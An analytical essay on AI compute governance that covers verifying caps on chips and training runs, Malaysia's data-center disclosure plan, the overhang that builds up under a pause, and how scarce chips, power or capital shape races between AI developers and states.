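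Preventing uncontrolled chip acquisition is also feasible for now because few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its installation, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection. A lower threshold would eventually make simpler, secret chip factories useful to a violator. But such a factory would be bigger and easier to find than the hidden data centers it supplied, so the data centers would become undetectable before the factory did.

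Hidden capacity gets harder to detect as the threshold falls, because each site gives off weaker signals and monitors have many more ordinary buildings to rule out. One draft treaty would monitor clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which draw about 20 kW, far too little for a satellite search to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out even deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

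If monitors can track every new chip, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The hidden stock then can't grow, and it falls further behind new chips each year. But better algorithms make the same chips more dangerous, so whether the hidden stock becomes a greater threat depends on how fast algorithms improve. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if governments started keeping complete records of chip sales well before they signed it.

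Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge limits to their argument. They consider only specialized AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. They also look only at technical feasibility, so preventing escape could be the hardest problem after all if a country refuses to admit inspectors. They don't think researchers should concentrate on finding hidden sites, since work on the other two problems may achieve more.

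### Working out what a cluster computes

Chips, power and money don't show whether a developer is training a model or running one, because both use the same chips, electricity and contracts. Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitors could tell the two apart from power use alone if a state wanted to mislead them. Temporary access to an operator's code would help, because monitors could then record what known kinds of work look like. Even for companies that aren't hiding anything, estimates are rough. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to run models and the rest for research and training. That estimate rests on reported figures, and Epoch's analysts have elsewhere estimated that large developers in general use 60 to 80% of their compute to run models.

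Monitors therefore need access to the site, its staff or its hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that hadn't been peer reviewed, proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a failure in one wouldn't ruin the whole system. The layers are meant for operations that use thousands of AI chips for months.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
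|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Basic versions common; none secure enough against a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers |
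| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations confidentially and safely | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own agencies | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

Governments could start using the layers that depend on people before the technical ones. How well these human layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, which nobody can measure in advance. The technical layers could be much more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around them until engineers solve several open problems.

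Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion, and stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit a data center, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could begin immediately if the host country agreed. Later, chips might confirm their location by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. Chips would first need better protection for the secret key that proves which chip is replying.

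Inspectors who know where the chips are also need to know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator records its work and inspectors check that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run. For example, 16,000 chips running for 72 days provide about 27.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm that 25 million of these went to answering customers, only 2.6 million remain, less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B on the same number of chips. This check is reliable only if inspectors can verify the operator's records. Rerunning a sample of the work would help, but the operator and the inspectors would both have to trust the computers used, since the sample could include trade secrets.

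Limiting the connections between chips might avoid some of this difficulty. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but wouldn't have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only small changes to existing technology, whereas most of the other methods they discuss need years of research.

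More intrusive checks would also create risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it, so they recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Developers would have good reason to resist devices that copy their data, even if they had nothing to hide.

### Training across many sites

Monitoring gets harder when developers spread a training run across several places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two cases in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, one company coordinates data centers in different locations, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many people contribute computers, and no central organization controls the run.

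New training methods make both easier by reducing how often the sites have to exchange data, in some cases by a factor of 500. Start-ups have used them to train models with about 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. Those models performed worse than others of similar size and were about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so decentralized training was still far from the frontier.

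Splitting a run across sites weakens the power signal most, because each site uses less electricity and needs less cooling than a single large one would, and some may fall below the 10 MW floor. It affects the chip ledger less, because the run still needs at least as many chips in total. But a ledger of specialized AI chips would miss consumer graphics cards that volunteers contribute. Financial records become harder to piece together, since several cloud companies may each hold part of the evidence. Kryś and colleagues say that detecting a run divided among providers would be difficult unless the providers shared information, and that efforts to check customers' identities aren't keeping pace.

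Using more sites also gives a monitor more chances to discover one. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding any one hidden site within a year, and the chances are independent, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one of ten. Smaller sites are harder to find, so the chance per site might fall to 5%, but the chance of finding at least one would still be 40%. More sites also mean more staff who could report a violation.

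A government can order a company to stop a distributed training run, but if a monitor found a fully decentralized run, there would be nobody to order. Kryś and colleagues say no one had achieved full decentralization when they wrote, although some developers were aiming for it. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead because these companies can adopt the same methods and have far more chips. For the next few years, then, monitors will probably learn most about frontier AI by watching a few very large companies.

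### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Governments can also require operators to report what outsiders can't see. Malaysia, where many Chinese companies rent computing power, proposed such a rule on 12 November 2026. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the plan, announced by trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani, would make companies planning data centers disclose the operators, the locations and the number of AI chips they bring into the country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, operators would also have to report their power use and largest cloud customers, and authorities would monitor each site throughout its life.

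Officials hope that power use will reveal whether imported chips are running in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware points out that power use can't give an exact chip count. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts and a newer B200 up to 1,000, so 7 MW of chip power could mean 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. The B200s together would have about 60% more computing power. Cooling and other equipment also use power, which adds uncertainty, and companies may store chips for months before installing them.

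Power data can still expose large discrepancies. A company that imported 10,000 H100s and reports 1 MW of demand is almost certainly not running most of them. Inspectors would then have to visit and check serial numbers to learn whether the chips were in storage or had left the country. The minister didn't say whether the law would require serial numbers or allow inspections.

By 24 November the plan had narrowed. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), operators will have to declare only the chips that US export controls cover. This suits a government that wants to help Washington stop smuggling, but it could leave out weaker chips, which Chinese companies ordered by the million in 2026 and which anyone measuring Malaysia's total computing power would also need to count.

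The ministry also lacked information about operators' Chinese customers. Operators had never had to provide it, and confidentiality agreements cover most of their contracts. Some operators may not have this information, because they rent space and power to companies that bring their own chips and have their own customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, suggested a secure, confidential reporting system that would let companies identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

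Another weakness is that the first licensing decisions may come before Malaysia has a complete register. Operators serving Chinese companies have to get American licenses by 17 February, while the government expects to introduce its data center bill in 2027. Malaysia also wants firmer evidence before it pursues anyone for re-exporting chips. Johari said on 18 November that officials would need shipping documents first and "cannot simply accuse", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

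Malaysia's plan would help identify who owns a data center and perhaps who rents it, but wouldn't require operators to report what their customers compute. The American rule on remote access goes slightly further by requiring exporters to report when Chinese companies use chips under the exemption for recommendation systems. But exporters learn about that use from the operators and their customers, and BIS can't confirm it from the number of chips or the power bill.

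## What builds up when only one input is restricted

An agreement to limit AI would probably restrict one thing, such as the size of training runs or the sale of chips, while companies kept expanding everything else. When the restriction ended, developers could use the surplus, and AI might then advance faster than before. Writers on AI policy call this surplus an overhang, and some cite it as a reason not to pause AI development.

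### Four kinds of overhang

"Overhang" has no settled meaning. The online essay *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its writer asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. This resembles the older sense in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, in which enough hardware exists to run many copies of a powerful system as soon as someone works out how to build one. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* has a more useful definition for debates about pauses: how far leading developers could quickly improve their systems, mainly by scaling up training, if they wanted to and the rules permitted it.

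An overhang is therefore capacity that accumulates unused during a restriction and that developers can put to work quickly when it ends. Its size can be expressed as a ratio:

overhang = effective compute of the largest run possible soon after the restriction ends ÷ effective compute of the largest run under the restriction

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result raises effective compute as much as doubling the chips would. A ratio of 1 means no overhang.

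Four things can accumulate, and they lose value at very different speeds:

| What accumulates | How long it keeps its value | What developers still need, and how long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips waiting for power | A few years | Power: months for on-site generators, 2 to 3 years for a very large plant |
| Powered sites waiting for chips | Decades for power lines and plants | Chips: about half a year if makers have them, about 2 years if a factory must expand |
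| Unspent capital | Indefinitely, and it buys more compute each year | Chips, and often a data center, which takes 1 to 2 years |
| Better algorithms waiting for compute | Indefinitely, unless a better method replaces them | Only enough chips and the time to train |

Stored chips fall behind newer ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 30% a year, so the same money would buy 1.7 times as much after two years. Energy efficiency improves even faster. If chips waited two years for electricity, their owner would get about twice as much compute by using the new supply to run current chips instead, and might do better to sell the old ones.

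Money gains value for the same reason, but companies may not have much of it to save. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If governments limited that spending, these companies would mostly borrow less, and investors might not offer them the money again.

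### A two-year cap on training runs

Suppose governments cap training runs for two years at the size of the largest run so far and restrict nothing else. Installed compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers have 2.6² ≈ 6.8 times as much hardware, and each unit of it does 3² = 9 times as much, so their effective compute is about 61 times what it was at the start.

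That figure is the level developers could reach, which isn't the same as the jump when the cap ends. They would have used the better algorithms in their capped runs all along, so their models would have kept improving:

| Effective compute of the largest run | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Soon after the cap ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1 | 7.8 | 61 | 61 and rising |
| Capped training runs | 1 | 3 | 9 | 61 |

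Effective compute would jump from 9 to 61, or 6.8-fold. Without a cap, it would grow 7.8-fold a year, so the jump equals about 11 months of ordinary progress. Developers would make that jump in the time needed to train a model, perhaps three or four months.

The jump would be larger if the cap kept developers from using their new algorithms. If they could use only threefold of the ninefold gain, effective compute would jump 20-fold when the cap ended. If they could use none of it, the jump would be the full 61-fold, or two years' progress at once.

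The example also assumes that the largest run always takes the same share of installed compute, but that share has grown in recent years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, which would make them 25 times larger after two years. Developers could reach that size only by taking more chips from other work. The largest single site may be a better guide to what a developer could use at once. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of about 11-fold every two years. A 7-fold to 11-fold jump in hardware therefore seems plausible for this case.

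### Are the two growth rates right?

The growth rate for hardware is well supported. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported on 18 November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that pace, total capacity will too. An older estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes the 2023 surge, so it would overstate the overhang from a cap that began now.

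The rate for algorithms is much less certain. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, lists both estimates alongside a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement between the first two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because one measured the compute needed to train models and the other the price of running them.

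Other estimates vary far more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted a statistical model that gave sixfold a year. It also compared models directly, which gave a median of tenfold, but individual comparisons ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold, probably between twofold and 50-fold. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, so it describes developers who are catching up better than those at the frontier. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6-fold a year when the model's size and data stay fixed.

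| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source | Level after two years (hardware × algorithms) | The 6.8-fold jump, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 17 | 16 |
| 3× | Epoch AI's 231 models | 61 | 11 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 243 | 8 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 676 | 7 |
| 60× | MIRI, for followers | 24,000 | 5 |

The level after two years depends heavily on which estimate is right, but the size of the jump does not, as long as developers can use new algorithms in capped runs. Faster algorithmic progress makes the overhang less of a problem and the cap less of a restriction, because models under the cap improve almost as fast as they would without it.

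*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers the most direct evidence on whether capped runs can use every new algorithm. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of recent years. At that scale, the innovations they tested improved training efficiency less than tenfold, while earlier research had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data.

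According to results cited in Epoch AI's review, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the design it replaced at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that advantage kept growing at the same rate, it would slightly more than double in a run 6.8 times larger. If developers made a similar discovery during the cap, effective compute would jump about 15-fold instead of 6.8-fold when the cap ended, measured against older methods.

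But the experiments were very small, and the researchers extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond them. Epoch AI also thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. It notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Developers could keep making such gains under a cap.

### Capping chips, power or spending instead

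Governments could restrict an input rather than the size of training runs. The table starts from the same growth rates and assumes that the largest run takes a fixed share of the compute in use. It also assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year, which is generous because researchers would have less compute for experiments in every row except the first two.

| What governments hold flat for two years | Level at the end | Level soon after the cap ends | Jump |
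|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 61 | None |
| Size of the largest training run | 9 | 61 | 6.8× |
| Yearly chip production | 20 | 20 | None |
| Power for data centers | 18 | 18 to 61 | Up to 3.4× |
| Yearly spending on compute | 26 | 26 to 63 | Up to 2.5× |

If chip production were held at the previous year's level, installed compute would still rise 2.2-fold in two years, because old chips keep working. But few unused chips would have built up by the time the cap ended. Chip makers would have had no reason to expand their factories, and an expansion takes about two years. Developers would have spare money, sites and power, and would compete for a limited supply of chips. A complete halt to production would hold the level at 9, as the cap on training runs does, but without a sudden jump afterwards.

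Under a power cap, owners could double their compute by replacing all their chips with the most efficient ones. When the cap ended, they would reach 61 only if they had kept buying chips they couldn't run and the power plants had already been built. If the cap had also stopped power plant construction, the missing power would take years to arrive.

A spending cap would leave companies with unspent money. Spending would otherwise have doubled each year, so after two years they would have saved up to four times their capped annual budget. If they could spend all of it at once, they would end up slightly above the level they would have reached without the cap, because chips would have become cheaper. But chip makers would have been selling only a quarter of that amount each year, so most of the money would stay unspent for a while or push up prices.

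The overhang is largest when a restriction covers how companies use chips, because the chips are already running and only the rule has to change. It is smaller when the restricted input takes years to build, and more of the delay then remains after the restriction ends.

### The argument that pauses backfire

The essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the worry and then argues against it. If governments banned progress in AI capabilities for several years, chips would keep improving. When the ban ended, developers would train far larger models than any before, until capabilities returned to their old trend. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new generation of models, and society would have less time to adapt, than if progress had been steady.

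AI Impacts adds that time is more useful near the most dangerous models, because researchers can learn more from them. A cap that leads to a rush through that range would waste the most useful months. It could also let competitors catch up with the leading companies during the pause.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people draw different conclusions from this argument. Some believe a pause would do net harm, others only that it would help less than it seems to, and still others that campaigning for one isn't worth the effort. The two-year example supports the second view more than the others, because the cap never makes AI more capable than it would have been without one.

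In the example, effective compute would pass 9 after about 13 months without a cap and after 24 with one, so the cap would give people 11 extra months with models below that level. They would then have about four months instead of 11 between 9 and 61, a loss of seven. The stronger claim, that the cap does net harm, holds only if a month with models between 9 and 61 is worth more than about one and a half months with models below 9. That could be true if the most dangerous abilities appear between those two levels, but it is less likely if they appear well below or well above them.

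Some versions of the worry assume exaggerated growth rates. A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagined a three-year pause after which a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute, which would require compute per dollar to quadruple every year. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their cost doubled every 13 months. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about a third each year, or 2.3-fold in three years.

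### Would chip makers, researchers and governments carry on as before?

The worry assumes that companies would keep buying chips during a pause. This is doubtful, according to the essay on other technologies, because AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for some specialized chips. If buyers believed a cap would last, they would order less. In the two-year example, if spending stayed flat, hardware would grow 2.8-fold instead of 6.8-fold, and the jump would also shrink to 2.8-fold.

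This objection is strong against a pause that covers all use of AI, but weaker against a cap on training alone, because companies would still want chips to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found in May 2026 that demand for this work was growing much faster than supply. Developers would use the chips they couldn't use for training to serve customers, and could return them to training when the cap ended, though they would lose sales.

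Chip orders would also depend on whether the cap was credible, because a buyer who expected cheating or an early repeal would keep buying. Governments don't yet have the best tools for enforcing a cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that building chips able to count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years, and that deploying them widely would take another four years. Until then, enforcement would depend on companies' reports and on inspections.

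A second reply is that algorithms would improve more slowly, because research needs compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that many efficiency gains require continued investment in compute. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 and found that many ideas looked good in small experiments but failed in large ones. Developers also learn from each large run how to do the next. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and that a pause would also slow the revenue and investment that fund further progress. After a pause, developers would therefore need longer to make good use of the extra hardware, and their first run at the new size might disappoint. But a cap on the size of runs doesn't limit the number of small experiments, and developers would have several times as many chips to run them on.

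Governments could also remove the cap gradually. If after two years they let the largest training run grow fivefold a year, about the recent trend, while installed compute kept growing 2.6-fold, training runs would catch up in a little under three years without ever growing faster than they do now. AI Impacts recommends planning for this from the start, with a ceiling that rises over time or with safety tests that replace it. This is the most convincing reply because it doesn't depend on how markets or researchers react, though governments would have to keep to the schedule while companies press them to go faster.

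### Searching for precedents

The essay on other technologies also looked for past cases in two datasets, one with 135 technologies and the other with 21 case studies. Out of several hundred graphs, it found only one in which an outside event interrupted progress and faster growth followed. New records for the fastest car nearly stopped after 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry. Engines kept improving, and from 1963 cars with jet engines broke the record repeatedly for two years, but speeds did not quite return to the old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

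The author suggests that governments rarely lift restrictions completely. American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt.

These precedents are a reason to doubt that catch-up growth is the normal result of a pause, but they are weak evidence of its size in AI. Few of the technologies had an outside interruption, so few could have shown the pattern, and hardly any had an input that was growing 2.6-fold a year.

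### What happened to restricted chips

Export controls on China offer a closer case, though they limit chips rather than training. Estimates in an Epoch AI database imply that Nvidia sold about 240,000 A800 and H800 chips, versions made for China, through 2023. In 2024 it sold about 960,000 H20s, which together had only as much computing power as about 144,000 H100s. Chinese developers used these chips to train competitive models with much less compute than American companies used, and DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months.

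Epoch AI finds this less surprising if algorithms improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Distillation can cut the computing needed by a factor of 30 or more, but mainly for matching what someone else has already built. Algorithms like these, which developers could apply on a larger scale if they got more chips, are the kind of overhang that the controls are most likely to have left in China. The H200s that reached ByteDance and Tencent from August 2026 were too few and too recent to show how large the effect would be.

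The 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would be a plainer example, though they are waiting for a government's permission rather than for power. That number is doubtful, but if it is right, the chips have about two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei expected to make in 2026. The stockpile loses value each month it is held.

CSIS reported that cloud companies had more chips than they could power, but there is less evidence that power shortages left many chips idle. By the end of 2025, sellers had delivered chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch calculated that gap by assuming that chips take one or two quarters to install, so it isn't evidence that power was the cause. CoreWeave's own figures suggest that installation delays were shrinking. The company said in May 2025 that installation took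 about three months, and by late 2025 it took only weeks.

Companies also find users for spare capacity quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which was short of compute. Prices for renting chips rose about 30% that year, which suggests that few powered chips stood unused. Owners of unpowered chips also have good reason not to wait, because newer chips displace older ones. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 more than half, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

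## How the scarce input changes the race between firms and states

Companies and governments stockpile chips partly because they fear a rival will get ahead. They are in a race when each gives up some caution for speed to avoid coming second. A firm that comes second may lose its customers, and a state may lose military or economic power. Which input is scarce affects how far ahead the leader is, how many rivals it has and how they try to catch up.

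### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race that later papers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

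A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, but when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety level to just below *s* − Δ, so its AI would succeed with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is safe from being overtaken when the two are equal, which gives its safety level:

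*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A leader whose lead is larger than the enmity can choose complete safety and still win.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases. When µ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

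| Teams | µ | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

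Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that danger rises as teams know more about capabilities, but this is only partly true in their model. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but developers already know roughly how good they are, so the last two columns matter more. Those columns differ by at most 11 percentage points here, and in the fourth case the risk is lower when everyone knows everyone's capabilities.

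A newer model suggests that secrecy does harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes this model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results probably differ because the teams in the older model choose once, whereas firms that compete over time can hold back as long as they see their rival doing the same. Inspectors and chip registries would create a situation closer to the newer model's.

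The 2013 model leaves out inputs and assigns each team's capability at random. In practice, chips, power and money determine much of a team's capability, and a shortage of any of them can change the size of the lead, the number of rivals and how bad it is to lose.

### Hoarding chips

When chips are scarce, how far the leading developer is ahead depends partly on who gets an allocation or a license. In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training, and the total might be fewer than 200,000, according to CNA. Officials dividing up so few chips can decide which Chinese developer leads.

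The allocation of scarce chips can also determine how many developers compete. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026; also summarized in the *Prizes* paper) show that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes toward speed. A government that gave its scarce chips to a few developers might therefore get a safer race at home, but it would also give them a better chance of catching up with foreign rivals.

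Rivals who expect a cutoff buy early. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent accumulated about a million of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, before the American ban of April 2025, according to Klotz in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*. In January 2026 Beijing asked some companies to stop ordering H200s because it feared a similar rush, according to Agarwal (2026) in *China asks tech companies to halt orders for Nvidia H200 AI chips*. Nvidia was also demanding full payment in advance, with no cancellations, which favored buyers with plenty of cash.

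Rented chips are harder to hoard than purchased ones. A week before the November 2026 rule on remote access, Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). But a reservation above the rule's threshold guarantees at most 90 days of use unless the operator gets a license. By contrast, companies that bought H20s before the earlier ban could keep using them.

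### Queuing for power

When power is the scarce input, the race starts years before anyone trains a model. Developers compete for land, turbines and places in the grid queue, and they hoard those places as others hoard chips. This probably led to some of the speculative grid requests in Texas. If PJM ran its proposed 12-month study one cycle at a time, a developer that just missed the deadline could lose a year.

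A lead in electric power changes slowly, and rivals can tell from permits and satellite images roughly who will have the most power two years ahead. The leader could therefore be more cautious in training than if a rival might double its chips within months. But a developer that has fallen behind in the queue for grid connections can do little to catch up except generate its own power, build abroad or train with fewer precautions.

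States with surplus electricity have a better chance of catching up. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how a country that is strong in chips can grow for a time and then run out of the electricity or water to use them, and how some shortages take much longer to fix than others. A state that built power plants early could gain on the leader during such a shortage if it could get chips. China has the electricity but has so far lacked the chips.

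### Racing for the next round of funding

If capital is the input that limits AI scaling, developers race to show results that persuade investors to pay for the next model. Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, is an early example. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts Z.ai's market value at $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and $65 billion in mid-July. The July value was more than 600 times the company's 2025 revenue of $105 million, so it rested almost entirely on expectations. Scores on public benchmarks affect Z.ai's share price very directly, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and the company planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money.

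A developer in this position has reason to release early and to put effort into whatever raises its score, which precautions seldom do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help in ten tests of building attacks on software. Investors had little reason to penalize this weakness, though the finding doesn't show that they caused it.

A shortage of capital also makes losing worse, because the firm that comes second may be unable to pay for another attempt. In the model, this counts as higher enmity, even if the rivals have nothing against each other. So a slump in funding could slow the growth of compute while making the remaining developers less careful.

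### Turning a compute gap into months

If two developers' compute grows at the same rate, the leader's advantage in months is:

lead = 12 × log(ratio of their compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

A leader with five times as much compute as its rival is 12 months ahead if both increase their compute fivefold a year, about the recent rate for the largest training runs. If both increase it 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for installed compute, the leader is 20 months ahead.

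Now suppose that a power shortage cuts the leader's growth to 2.5-fold a year while the follower continues at fivefold:

| | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Months for the follower to reach the leader's present level | Months since the leader was at the follower's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| After 1 year | 12.5 | 5 | 6.8 | 12 |
| After 2 years | 31 | 25 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
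| After 28 months | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns both measure how many months behind the follower is. After a year, the follower needs only 6.8 months to reach the leader's level, but the backward-looking measure is still 12 months. Most published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models look backward in this way, counting the months since an American model first performed as well as the Chinese one. They would be slow to show that an American power shortage was letting China catch up.

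Chip controls, by contrast, widen the lead. If the leader kept growing fivefold a year and the follower slowed to 2.5-fold, the ratio between them would double to ten within a year, and the lead would grow from 12 to about 17 months.

A lead in compute can translate into a shorter lead in capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gap equals more than 20 months of growth. But Kimi K2 Thinking came out only about seven months after OpenAI's o3, the first American model to clearly pass its score. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is three times too high, the compute gap is still over a year. Better algorithms and distillation probably explain much of the difference between the two gaps.

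### How far behind were Chinese developers?

Epoch AI compares released models on an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute each run their own tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the Institute's findings on cybersecurity tasks, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a more recent comparison by Epoch.

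| Chinese models | Period | Months behind | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available at each date | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 | CAISI |
| Leading open-weight models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 | AI Security Institute |
| GLM-5.3 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

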